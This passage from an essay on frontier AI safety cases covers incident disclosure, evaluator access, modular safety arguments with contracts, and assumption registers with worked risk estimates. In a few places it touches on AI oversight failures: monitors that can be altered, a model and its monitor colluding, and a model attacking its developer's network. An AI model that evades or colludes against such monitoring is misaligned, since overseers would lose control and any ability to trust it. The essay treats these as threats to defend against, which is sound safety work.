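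OpenAI also set a deadline of six business days for disclosing future cases that are ready and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases can take longer, and legal or security duties can delay the details. The deadlines would still be a considerable improvement, since the earliest of the six incidents dated from the previous October. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI had also reported incidents months after they happened.

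Developers have also slowed their work. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the new safety requirements slow its releases. InfoCom reports that Anthropic put off the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it said was independent of any safety incidents. A company concerned only with market share would avoid such delays unless they also helped it commercially. Thompson's *Frontier Overhangs* (2026) suggests that they might, because slowing down may be sincere but would also give the leading labs useful time to deal with imbalances caused by their models' rapid progress.

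OpenAI's guidelines are stronger evidence against a purely commercial explanation, because they add premises about the company itself. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* covers operational practices and incident investigations as well as technical safeguards. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, several senior managers review each safety case, and any of them can veto the training run.

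OpenAI is trying to change the incentives of the people who write and approve safety cases by making managers in charge of a run answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. Whether this broadens the scope of the cases depends on how the reviews work. A manager whose rating suffers when a case fails might prefer a narrow one, unless the company also marks down cases for what they leave out.

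Developers can also point to the outside reviews they have invited, though the terms vary. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo agreed that OpenAI could redact confidential information from its work inside the company, but could not redact a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something its staff said, Apollo can report the refusal. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI chooses who is interviewed.

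These terms are better than those of the summer review, when evaluators could not disclose redactions. But Zvi observes that none of the four groups OpenAI has invited will check whether the company follows its own safety practices. The reviews therefore leave out a premise that the sketches also leave out. They also give evaluators less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

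Publishing a safety case also exposes a developer to criticism. Google DeepMind published its scheming case and the tests behind it, which allowed Barrett and colleagues to look for faults. A company that published nothing would have avoided this scrutiny. The reviewers acknowledged that criticism could discourage developers from sharing safety cases, and said that the gaps they found reflected the state of the field rather than a failing unique to Google DeepMind.

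### Honest confidentiality and convenient omission

Secrecy about a security flaw is reasonable while someone could still exploit it. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), the company first reports flaws it finds in other organisations' software privately, and usually waits for the software maker's consent before going public. A developer could likewise keep flaws in its own defences private until it had fixed them, then publish them. If it withheld the details long after the fix, outsiders would have reason to doubt that security was the motive.

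The risk of helping attackers justifies withholding evidence for a premise, but rarely the premise itself. A developer that writes "this case assumes that no state steals the weights" tells attackers very little, and Anthropic already states publicly that some insiders fall outside its security standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gives examples of other things a company could disclose without revealing how its defences work, such as which attackers it plans to withstand or that skilled testers had tried a particular attack and failed.

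The most informative evidence would be whether a developer withholds bad news more often than good news when neither would help an attacker or a competitor. The comparison has to exclude facts such as unrepaired weaknesses, which are dangerous to publish as well as unfavourable. It could include the share of alerts that staff answered on time.

Suppose an outside reviewer with full access identifies 100 facts that would be harmless to publish, 30 of them unfavourable to the developer, and the developer withholds 20 of the 100. If it ignored how the facts made it look, about 6 of the 20 would be unfavourable. The chance of 14 or more would be well below one in a thousand, so that result would strongly suggest that the developer withheld facts because they were unfavourable. Anthropic withheld examples that lowered METR's opinion of the company's monitoring, but there are too few of them for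 this test, and some may have been sensitive.

The reviewer would have to judge which facts are harmless, and readers would need some way to check that judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly because this makes it harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. But even an evaluator with no product to sell can leave information out. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, which Cotra says aimed for this kind of transparency, omitted the prompts its researchers used.

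A count of withheld facts would also leave out facts the developer never collected. The reviewer should ask what the developer decided not to measure, and whether it stopped measuring something after the results became unfavourable.

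## How a separate argument can supply a missing premise

Someone writing a safety case about misuse may know little about datacentre security and may not be allowed to see the records. The company's security team has the knowledge and the records. If that team writes its own argument that the weights are secure, the misuse case can cite it instead of assuming that they are. Goemans and colleagues similarly suggested that templates like theirs could become building blocks for a full safety case.

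The blocks fit together only if whoever writes each one states what it proves and under what conditions. Aircraft engineers worked out a way to do this more than twenty years ago.

### Modules, guarantees and contracts

In some aircraft, many functions share computers, and engineers can rearrange or add functions over the aircraft's life. A safety case for one arrangement would need rewriting after every change, and a case for every possible arrangement would cost too much. According to REF's *The Goal Structuring Notation*, the defence companies QinetiQ and BAE Systems asked the University of York in 2000 for a way to build safety cases from parts.

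Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, proposed dividing a safety case into modules, which engineers combine as follows:

1. The author of a module states its guarantee, the claim that it proves for others to use.
2. The author lists its assumptions, the claims that it relies on but does not prove.
3. The author describes the setting in which the guarantee holds, such as the version of the system and how people operate it.
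4. The author of another module, who needs the claim, cites the guarantee.
5. Whoever combines the modules checks that the guarantee meets the need and that the two settings are compatible, then records the match in a contract.

The idea comes from software engineering, where programmers can rewrite the inside of a component without rechecking the rest of the program, as long as the component still does what its contract requires. Similarly, a security team could replace its access controls without rechecking the misuse case if the guarantee still held.

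Kelly gives the example of a system with three functions. Separate arguments show that each function is safe, but the system is safe only if the functions are also independent of one another. Kelly puts that claim in its own module. Testing AI agents individually leaves a similar claim about independence unsupported.

Kelly wanted authors to list every assumption at the boundary of a module, including those deep in its argument. He cites the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket as an example of the harm undeclared assumptions can do. Engineers had reused navigation software that worked on Ariane 4 but could not handle the new rocket's higher horizontal speed. The software failed on Ariane 5's first flight, in 1996, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch.

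Modules and contracts are now part of Goal Structuring Notation, the diagram convention maintained by SCSC. A claim is drawn as a rectangle, and a small module symbol in its corner means the claim is public, so other modules may cite it. A module that cites the claim repeats it in a rectangle called an "away goal", with the name of the supporting module at the bottom. A contract is drawn as a rectangle with smaller rectangles attached at two opposite corners.

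Kelly's original contract was a table of matched claims. *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, by Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, describes how a group of aerospace companies tried it on an aircraft system. The companies found it hard to fit everything into a table, which also had no place to explain why one claim supported another, so they proposed writing the contract as a short argument in the same notation. SCSC now accepts tables but recommends an argument where the claims do not match exactly.

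Under SCSC's standard, people combining modules must match each claim that needs support with a public claim in another module, whichever form they use. They must also check that the settings are consistent, that every cited item exists, and that the support is sufficient.

Consistency was the hardest part in practice. Fenn and colleagues considered it unrealistic to expect independently written modules to describe their settings in the same terms, so the engineers have to show that the guarantee meets the need in the setting where it arises, and that all the stated conditions can be true at once. This takes judgement, and Fenn and colleagues left it for further work.

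### How carmakers and railways pass assumptions on

Car parts often come from suppliers that do not know which vehicle will use them. Electronic Specifier's *Components taken out of context* explains that ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic safety, introduced the "safety element out of context" for such parts. The supplier develops the part for an imagined vehicle and lists its assumptions.

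Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) divides these assumptions into conditions of use, such as timing limits and safety mechanisms elsewhere in the vehicle, and conditions of the environment, such as electrical characteristics. The supplier also writes a safety manual with instructions for the carmaker on installing, configuring and testing the part.

The carmaker then has to check the assumptions against the real vehicle. Suppose a chip supplier assumes the vehicle will cut the power within 10 milliseconds of a fault warning, but the vehicle takes 50. The chip may pass every test and still be unsafe in that vehicle. The carmaker has to speed up the response, or the supplier has to show that the chip is safe with the longer delay. If nobody compares the two figures, the supplier's evidence is still correct, but it doesn't show whether the chip is safe in that vehicle.

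When several companies are involved, it can be unclear who does which work. *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) describes difficulties in dividing safety work among carmakers, their direct suppliers and chip makers.

Railways have a stricter rule for open assumptions. Under EN 50129, the European standard for safety cases in railway signalling, the supplier of a component lists its "safety-related application conditions", such as a maximum time between inspections. Whoever writes the safety case for the larger system must show that the system fulfils each condition, or add the condition to that system's own list. Conditions that the design cannot fulfil eventually reach the railway's operator, for example as maintenance rules. An assessor can trace each condition from list to list and find any that are missing.

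Like the chip supplier, a developer that sells access to an AI model does not know how each customer will use it. The developer could give customers a list of conditions, such as keeping a certain classifier switched on and not letting the model run code unsupervised. But a small business with a chatbot probably doesn't have safety engineers to check such a list, as a carmaker does. For those customers, the developer would do better to enforce the conditions in software where it can.

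Lee and colleagues warned that the supplier can update the model without notice, so the contract should also name the version that the guarantee covers and require the supplier to give notice before any change.

### A security module for the misuse sketch

In their misuse sketch, Clymer and colleagues argue that risk stays below the threshold if the safeguards remain in place and staff follow the procedural policies. A separate top-level claim covers the safeguards, but none covers the policies, even though the developer cites them as evidence. Matching each condition with a claim would reveal this gap.

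The claim about safeguards is false if someone steals the weights or switches off a classifier, so it needs a security module. The following example, with invented details, shows what the developer's security team might write.

| Part of the module | Content |
|---|---|
| Guarantee | There is less than a 1% chance that a covered attacker will copy the weights or disable the safeguards during the period |
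| Attackers covered | Criminal groups, industrial spies, and any employee or contractor acting alone |
| Period | 12 months from release |
| Setting | All copies of the released model are in two named datacentres, and customers can use it only through the developer's online service |
| Assumptions | The datacentres' owner cannot read the weights, and the developer keeps the safeguards running for all ordinary use |
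| Evidence | A register of every copy, access records, an outside audit, break-in attempts by hired testers posing as outsiders and employees, trials of the limit on outgoing data, and records showing that two people approved each change to the safeguards |
| Exclusions | Theft by states, employees who work together, distillation, and later versions of the model |

The 1% figure would rest partly on expert judgement, because no practical number of failed break-ins could establish it. The evidence can also narrow the guarantee. In an example from Fenn and colleagues, a claim about the separation of programs on an aircraft's computer applies to only two sections of the computer, but this limit appears only in a note lower in the argument. If the hired testers examined only one datacentre, the security team should say so in the guarantee, not just in an appendix.

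One of the module's assumptions is that the developer keeps the safeguards running, so the misuse case also needs an operations module, with evidence such as monitoring logs and drill results. The two modules together have to support the claim that the safeguards stay in place.

A module can be published without revealing how the defences work, because SCSC's standard lets authors share its public claims and their conditions while keeping the rest of the argument private. The standard makes the module's author responsible for ensuring that the public part matches the private part. When a developer wants to release a model, an outside reviewer with access to both parts would be a better check.

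### A guarantee that does not cover states

The misuse sketch is about novices, but it needs protection against anyone whose stolen copy of the model could reach them. That includes states, which the security module excludes. The module is therefore insufficient, even though it covers criminal groups that are far more capable than novices.

The contract between the two arguments fails even if both arguments are sound. In a simpler example from SCSC, a claim must hold seven days a week, but the supporting argument covers only Monday to Friday. The contract here would fail in the same way if the developer extended the deployment to 18 months, because the security guarantee ends after 12.

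The earlier invented figures show how much the mismatch matters. The assistant adds $30 million of risk a year with safeguards and $80 million without them. If *q* is the chance that novices get the model without safeguards from the start of the year, the expected added risk in millions of dollars is

30 × (1 − *q*) + 80 × *q* = 30 + 50*q*.

Suppose that the threshold is $31 million. The misuse case then needs *q* to be at most 2%, and the module's 1% seems well within that limit. But if there is also a 4% chance that a state steals the weights, and every such theft leads to a leak, *q* could be as high as 5%. At 5%, the added risk would be $32.5 million, which is over the threshold.

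The developer could strengthen its security until the guarantee covers theft by states, which may be impossible at present. It could limit the misuse case's conclusion to cases where no state steals the weights. Or it could add a module arguing that states rarely leak what they steal. If only one theft in ten led to a leak, *q* would be at most 1.4% and the added risk would be $30.7 million. That would leave 0.6 percentage points for everything else that could separate the model from its safeguards, including the developer's lapses.

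Even then, the calculation would not cover the state's own use of the model. The misuse sketch relies on experts to rule out other routes to harm. They would have to consider a state with its own copy of the model and no safeguards, but the sketch includes no instruction to do so.

### Does splitting a case hide the connections?

Feakins and colleagues object to dividing safety cases by life-cycle stage. They criticise earlier work by Hilton and colleagues for including a separate "pretraining safety case" for the first and largest stage of training. In their view, decisions at different stages affect one another, and separate cases would prevent anyone from evaluating the system as a whole.

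In one of their examples, a model learns about dangerous weapons because its pretraining data includes the subject. The developer then uses human feedback to train the model to refuse harmful requests, but this may also make it more inclined to flatter users. Somebody has to decide whether to accept that side effect. If separate teams wrote the cases about pretraining and refusals, neither might consider it.

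In their sample argument, Feakins and colleagues divide the controls for each hazard into development, deployment and post-deployment, but keep them all in a single safety case. They are concerned that if there were separate cases, nobody would be responsible for the whole.

Kelly had already answered a similar objection about aircraft, arguing that modular safety cases can deal with the behaviour of a whole system because engineers can examine combinations and interactions in dedicated modules. Contracts can also make dependencies between modules easier to see. Suppose that a pretraining module guarantees that a model lacks detailed knowledge of pathogens because the developer filtered the data, and that a deployment module relies on this. If the developer later lets customers fine-tune the model, they might teach it the missing material. The contract would show that the deployment module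 can no longer rely on the guarantee, which might be easy to miss in one long document.

But a contract can record only the connections somebody has noticed. Bate and Kelly (2003) add that modular arguments require a system designed with properties such as independence in mind. Aircraft engineers can keep programs apart on a shared computer, but AI developers can't separate stages of training in the same way, because each stage changes the same weights and can undo the effects of an earlier one. Feakins and colleagues are therefore right to be wary of separate cases for each stage.

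Feakins and colleagues' objection is weaker against a separate module for security or operations. Kelly recommended that module boundaries follow the division of labour between teams and companies, with as few cross-references as possible. Security staff and model testers gather different evidence, and most of the security evidence stays valid if the model's refusals change. Feakins and colleagues themselves note that engineers have traditionally kept safety cases and security cases separate.

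Some connections between the arguments would remain. For example, a model that is good at hacking might attack the company's network from inside. The security team would need the model's testers to guarantee that it cannot, or would have to add the model to its list of attackers. The developer should also make one person responsible for the contracts and the overall conclusion.

### Premises that modules cannot supply

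When two modules rely on each other, both of their guarantees can lack support. Suppose the security team relies on an AI monitor to catch dishonest employees, and the monitoring team relies on the company's security to stop anyone from altering the monitor. Each team's guarantee matches the other's assumption, so the contracts look complete. But an employee who alters the monitor makes both guarantees false, and neither team has evidence that this won't happen.

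SCSC's standard forbids a claim from supporting itself, directly or through other claims. Two modules may still support each other if the claims involved are separate. For example, the misuse team could cite the security of the weights, and the security team could cite the misuse team's identity checks on customers, as long as the evidence for those checks doesn't depend on the weights being secure.

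The teams responsible for the monitor could avoid circular reasoning by using outside evidence. For example, an auditor might inspect the monitor before deployment, keep a copy that no employee can alter, and regularly compare it with the version in use. The security team could then rely on the monitor without relying on its own claim that nobody has changed the monitor.

For other premises, nobody can write a separate argument because nobody has the evidence. The misuse calculation, for example, relies on society staying as resilient as the experts assumed. A health ministry could report how many hospital beds are available, but it could not guarantee that level of resilience. Similarly, nobody could write a module showing that AI agents from many companies will interact safely on the open internet, although the operator of one platform could write one about the agents on that platform.

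Under the railway rule, the operator takes on conditions that the designers cannot fulfil. Society has no equivalent operator to take on a condition about public trust or the combined effects of every company's models. The developer therefore has to leave such a premise open in its safety case and record it in a register, where somebody can at least watch for signs that it no longer holds.

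## Keeping a register of assumptions

Even after a developer has written every module it can, some premises of its safety case will have no supporting argument. An assumption register is a maintained list of these premises. Each premise has an owner who watches for signs that it has become false, and the developer decides in advance what to do if that happens.

### What an entry contains

Suppose a developer plans to offer a model through its own online service throughout 2027, and its misuse case relies on the weights staying secure. One entry, with invented details, might look like this:

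| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact wording | Until 31 December 2027, nobody outside the company obtains a usable copy of the weights |
| Claims that depend on it | The safeguards keep misuse risk below the threshold; the company can withdraw the model |
| Owner | The head of security, who can cut off all access to the weights without asking anyone |
| Present evidence | An outside audit from October 2026, which did not consider attacks by states |
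| Warning sign | More than 50 gigabytes leave the weight servers in a day, or staff find a copy on a machine missing from the inventory |
| Review date | Every three months, and before any move to a new datacentre |
| If it fails | Stop relying on the safety case, warn the authorities within a day, and estimate the risk from a copy without safeguards |

The exact wording matters because two people can agree that "the weights are secure" but disagree about whether that covers theft by an employee. When an assumption fails, staff can use the list of dependent claims to see what else they can no longer rely on.

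*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published model for such an entry. Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, including which component it affects, how severe it is, what should prompt a new evaluation, and what risk remains after mitigation. They also want a record of who raised each doubt and, if it was dismissed, why. This would be useful in a register, because staff leave and their successors may not know whether anyone examined a premise. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards on two case studies, which shows that people can fill them in but not that the cards prevent accidents.

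*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots, adds that a monitored assumption needs a stated rate for checking the signal and a deadline for the response. A warning is of little use if it arrives too late for anyone to intervene safely.

### Building a register from a published sketch

Most of the premises that a sketch mentions but doesn't argue for are in its scope statements, context boxes and side-claims. A reviewer can copy these out and check, for each statement, whether the top claim would still follow if that statement were false. If it would, the statement is background. If not, the reviewer looks for a supporting argument in the sketch or in another module, and enters the statement in the register if there is none.

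One example is the miniature sketch by Buhl and colleagues, which argues that a model lacks the capability to cause an event with 1,000 or more deaths.

| Statement in the sketch | What follows if it is false | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People use the model through the developer's online service | Someone with a copy could train it beyond the allowed amount without the developer knowing | Register: the weights stay secure |
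| An AI assistant flags suspected violations to staff | The conclusion still follows, because an inability argument does not rely on safeguards | Background |
| The tests allow for a year of better prompting and scaffolding | If these improve faster, the model may become able to cause the harm | Register: improvements stay within the allowance |
| The developer prepares a new safety case once the allowance is used up | The old case stays in use after its evidence has expired | Register: someone measures the improvements and starts the new case |

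The AI assistant is the most visible safety measure in the sketch, but this argument doesn't depend on it. In a case that relied on safeguards, the same statement would belong in the register.

Side-claims deserve particular attention because they are often the main source of remaining doubt, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) note in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. For instance, the cyber template includes the premise that individually acceptable risks are also acceptable together. If that premise is false, the top claim can be false even when all its subclaims are true. The register would also include the debate sketch's claim that the oracle adds no risk.

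To find premises that the writers never stated, reviewers can go through the evidence and ask what has to be true for each result to apply to the real deployment. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on securing AI agents, recommends recording with each test which behaviour it does and does not exercise. When Barrett and colleagues reviewed Google DeepMind's case, two of them each checked every element in one branch of the argument and then criticised the other's work. Reviewers could build a register in the same way.

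### A worked example

Suppose the developer has shown a risk of r = 0.1% if every premise holds, and the register has four entries, with estimates invented for this example. Each entry adds to this risk the chance that its premise fails multiplied by the chance of harm if it does, as in the earlier bound.

| Premise | Chance of failure | Chance of harm if it fails | Added risk (percentage points) |
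|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stay secure | 5% | 4% | 0.20 |
| Staff follow the procedures | 10% | 1% | 0.10 |
| No third party makes a harmful change | 20% | 0.5% | 0.10 |
| Interacting systems stay safe | 30% | 0.1% | 0.03 |

The four premises add 0.43 percentage points, with the one most likely to fail adding the least. The bound on the total risk is therefore 0.53%, more than five times what the developer showed.

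Halving the chance of theft would remove 0.10 points. Making the procedures perfect would remove as much, and so would proving that the model posed no risk while the premises held. The developer should compare the costs of these options before choosing. In their 2025 paper on confidence, Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking doubts by their effect on confidence and on the logic of the argument, how likely they are to prove justified, and how much work it would take to resolve them.

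Slow harms to society have no row, because the bound counts only the kind of harm that the safety case defines. They still need an entry, even without a number, so that readers can see whether anyone is watching for them. Society's resilience also affects every row. If a weaker health system made harm 50% more likely, whether or not every premise holds, the bound would rise from 0.53% to about 0.8%.

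In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend adding up doubts as a general way to measure confidence, though they still consider it appropriate in some circumstances. Their objection is that the result is very pessimistic and largely ignores the structure of the argument. The register is only meant to put an upper limit on the harm from a list of possible failures, and addition is valid for that.

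### When the estimates are rough

Nobody could know the figures in the example very accurately. Suppose the chance of harm after each failure could be up to ten times higher or lower than the estimate. Theft could then add from 0.02 to 2 points, and interactions from 0.003 to 0.3. If the estimate for interactions were ten times too low and the others were right, interactions would move from last place to first.

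The ranking is then much less reliable than it looks. If each of the four estimates were equally likely to be ten times too high, correct or ten times too low, independently of the others, theft would be the largest item in only four cases out of nine, and interactions in one out of nine.

Uncertainty also raises the average risk, because an estimate ten times too low changes the average more than one ten times too high. Under the same assumption, the average is 3.7 times the original estimate, and the bound rises to about 1.7%. If all four estimates are equally uncertain, the ranking of their averages stays the same. But if only the figure for interactions is this uncertain, its average is 0.11 points, which puts it above procedures and third-party changes.

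A developer might therefore do best to start by studying interactions, for example by testing a team of agents on the company's own tasks. That could cost far less than halving the chance of theft, and it would show whether interactions need expensive protection.

The chance that procedures fail could be much higher than 10%. Bloomfield and Rushby rework an example from Barrett and colleagues about whether a developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The estimated confidence was 48% that monitoring would detect all novel attacks within a day, 81% that staff would then revise the safety case within five days, and 56% that the system would be offline within another day. Each step depends on the one before, so the confidence in all three is 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56, or about 22%.

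The register entry for that promise would therefore list a 78% chance of failure. If a failure had the same 1% chance of causing harm, the entry would add 0.78 percentage points, nearly four times as much as theft. The chance of harm would probably be lower, because detecting a single attack a few hours late would count as a failure.

### Dynamic safety cases

A review every three months may be too slow for a system that changes every week. In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases for frontier AI, in which the developer links claims to measured indicators and reviews a claim when its indicator crosses a threshold.

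Self-driving cars already have a standard for such indicators, UL 4600. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that a claim is false if its indicator crosses the threshold, but can also be false while the indicator looks normal. Lagging indicators count past events, such as crashes. Leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a car's fail-safes, give earlier warning. UL 4600 does not allow a company to rely on lagging indicators alone.

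For the premise that staff follow procedures, slow responses in drills could be a leading indicator, and real alerts that staff missed could be a lagging one. Ratiu and colleagues describe measures ranging from slowing a vehicle to grounding the whole fleet. An AI developer could similarly start by cutting off a model's internet access and, if necessary, withdraw the model.

In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) update confidence in a claim automatically. They tested their method in a driving simulation with a vision system that had found 2,334 traffic cones in earlier tests and missed 106. As the simulated car drove, software counted the video frames in which the system missed too large a share of the nearby cones. Confidence in the claim rose gradually without such frames and dropped as soon as one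 occurred. They deliberately made this drop larger than it would be under standard probability theory.

Their method suits a premise that produces many observations, such as whether staff answer alerts on time. It would be misleading for theft, because confidence would rise during months without an alarm even if a thief had gone unnoticed. *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (2019) notes that a monitor also cannot reveal a false assumption about conditions the system never encounters. A developer cannot learn whether its emergency shutdown works from a year without an emergency, so it also needs drills.

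Most published uses since 2024 are outside frontier AI. Lee and colleagues build on Cârlan and colleagues' proposal and link claims to live measurements, but their worked example is the government system that evaluates tenders. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a car system that combines a safety case with a monitor for unfamiliar inputs. The review also describes work that connects monitoring to certification, so that a change in conditions can lead to new evidence and another safety evaluation.

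The misuse sketch has something similar for frontier AI. If continued red-teaming shows that risk is heading for the threshold, a one-month deadline starts. But the sketch has no such indicator for theft or lapses in procedure. Gohar and colleagues add that these systems respond only to triggers specified beforehand, so a developer also needs scheduled reviews to catch other changes.

### Who accepts the remaining doubts

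Some entries will still be open when a developer has to decide whether to release a model. Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, allows a doubt to remain if people have examined it and consciously accepted it, unless the doubt is credible and would change the conclusion.

Their 2025 report sorts the remaining doubts by risk:

- **Significant:** the doubt is above the threshold for concern by itself, so the developer has to eliminate or reduce it.
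- **Minor:** the doubt is below the threshold, but many like it could exceed the threshold together. Ten might be acceptable and a hundred not.
- **Manageable:** a group of minor doubts is below the threshold even when added together.
- **Negligible:** the doubt is so trivial that even many similar ones would not matter.

Only manageable and negligible doubts may remain at the final assessment. Suppose the threshold for concern in the worked example is 0.15 points, so theft is significant at 0.20. Procedures, third-party changes and interactions are each minor, but together they add 0.23 points, so they are not manageable as a group. The developer would have to reduce the risk of theft and deal with one of the two 0.10-point items, which would bring the total for these three down to 0.13.

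Once a doubt is accepted, the assessment of the argument's logic leaves it out. In Assurance 2.0, the developer must justify treating a doubt as residual, and human evaluators must agree that the remaining risk is negligible. The assessor then gives a final judgement on the system, with reasons, in a "sentencing statement".

Frontier AI companies often make this judgement themselves, as Anthropic does under its own policy. A company could at least require that the person who accepts a doubt neither owns the premise nor manages the release. It could also record that person's name and reasons in the register.

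### How registers fail

An entry can be too vague to disprove. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer half marks for its treatment of assumptions, because its framework acknowledged that safety cases need many but did not state them. The assessment suggested examples, such as the assumption that the model and its monitor do not collude. If the owner of an entry can't describe an observation that would prove it false, the entry needs rewording.

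Numbers can make an entry less vague, but they can also make a guess look like a measurement. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of each problem. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were far too low, although engineers had serious concerns about its seals in cold weather. A register should therefore give a range for each estimate, record who made it and their reasoning, and include serious concerns that nobody can quantify.

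Barrett and colleagues propose having language models play a panel of experts who estimate probabilities, partly because others could then reproduce the result. But models can make the same mistake every time, so a reproducible estimate may still be wrong. Where it can, the developer should compare these estimates with real outcomes, such as the results of drills.

An owner may also lack the authority to act. If the head of security notices a theft but only the head of product can restrict the model, the response could stall while they argue about whether the evidence is strong enough. The company should give the owner authority to take the first step, or choose an owner who already has it.

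Registers can also become lists that nobody reads. The Nimrod's safety case recorded many hazards as "open", and the aircraft kept flying. A company can prevent this by blocking releases while any entry is overdue for review, and by showing executives the few most important entries. Barrett and colleagues recommend presenting confidence visually, because executives may have little technical background. *Accountable partial understanding* likewise aims to make critical assumptions visible without listing every background belief.

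Auditors can test whether a register that looks complete actually works by making a harmless change that should affect it, such as giving an agent an extra tool or switching off one source of monitoring data. They then check whether staff notice the change, identify the affected claims and withdraw the outdated evidence.

Premises that nobody thought of are the hardest problem. Ratiu and colleagues suggest watching for losses that occur while all the lower-level indicators look normal, which would show that the set of indicators is incomplete. After any incident, a developer can also check whether the register listed the assumption that failed. For Anthropic's misconfigured cybersecurity tests, that entry would be "test environments built by partners are offline". If the entry is missing, the developer should add it and check its other assumptions about partners.

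Before any incident, two reviewers can list premises independently and use the overlap to estimate the total, much as ecologists estimate animal populations by recapturing marked animals. Suppose one finds 12 premises and the other 10, with 8 on both lists. The second reviewer found two-thirds of the first reviewer's premises. If the second reviewer found the same share of all premises, there are about 15 in total, of which the two have found 14. The true number is probably higher, because both reviewers are likely to miss the same obscure premises.

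The developer can also add a row for any assumptions still missing from the register, like the "something missing here" side-claim in Assurance 2.0. This row could use a 1% chance of failure, which is the upper end of the retraction rates that Ord and colleagues cite, and a 4% chance of harm if the missing assumptions fail, the same as for theft. It would then add 0.04 percentage points of risk, slightly more than interactions add in the worked example.
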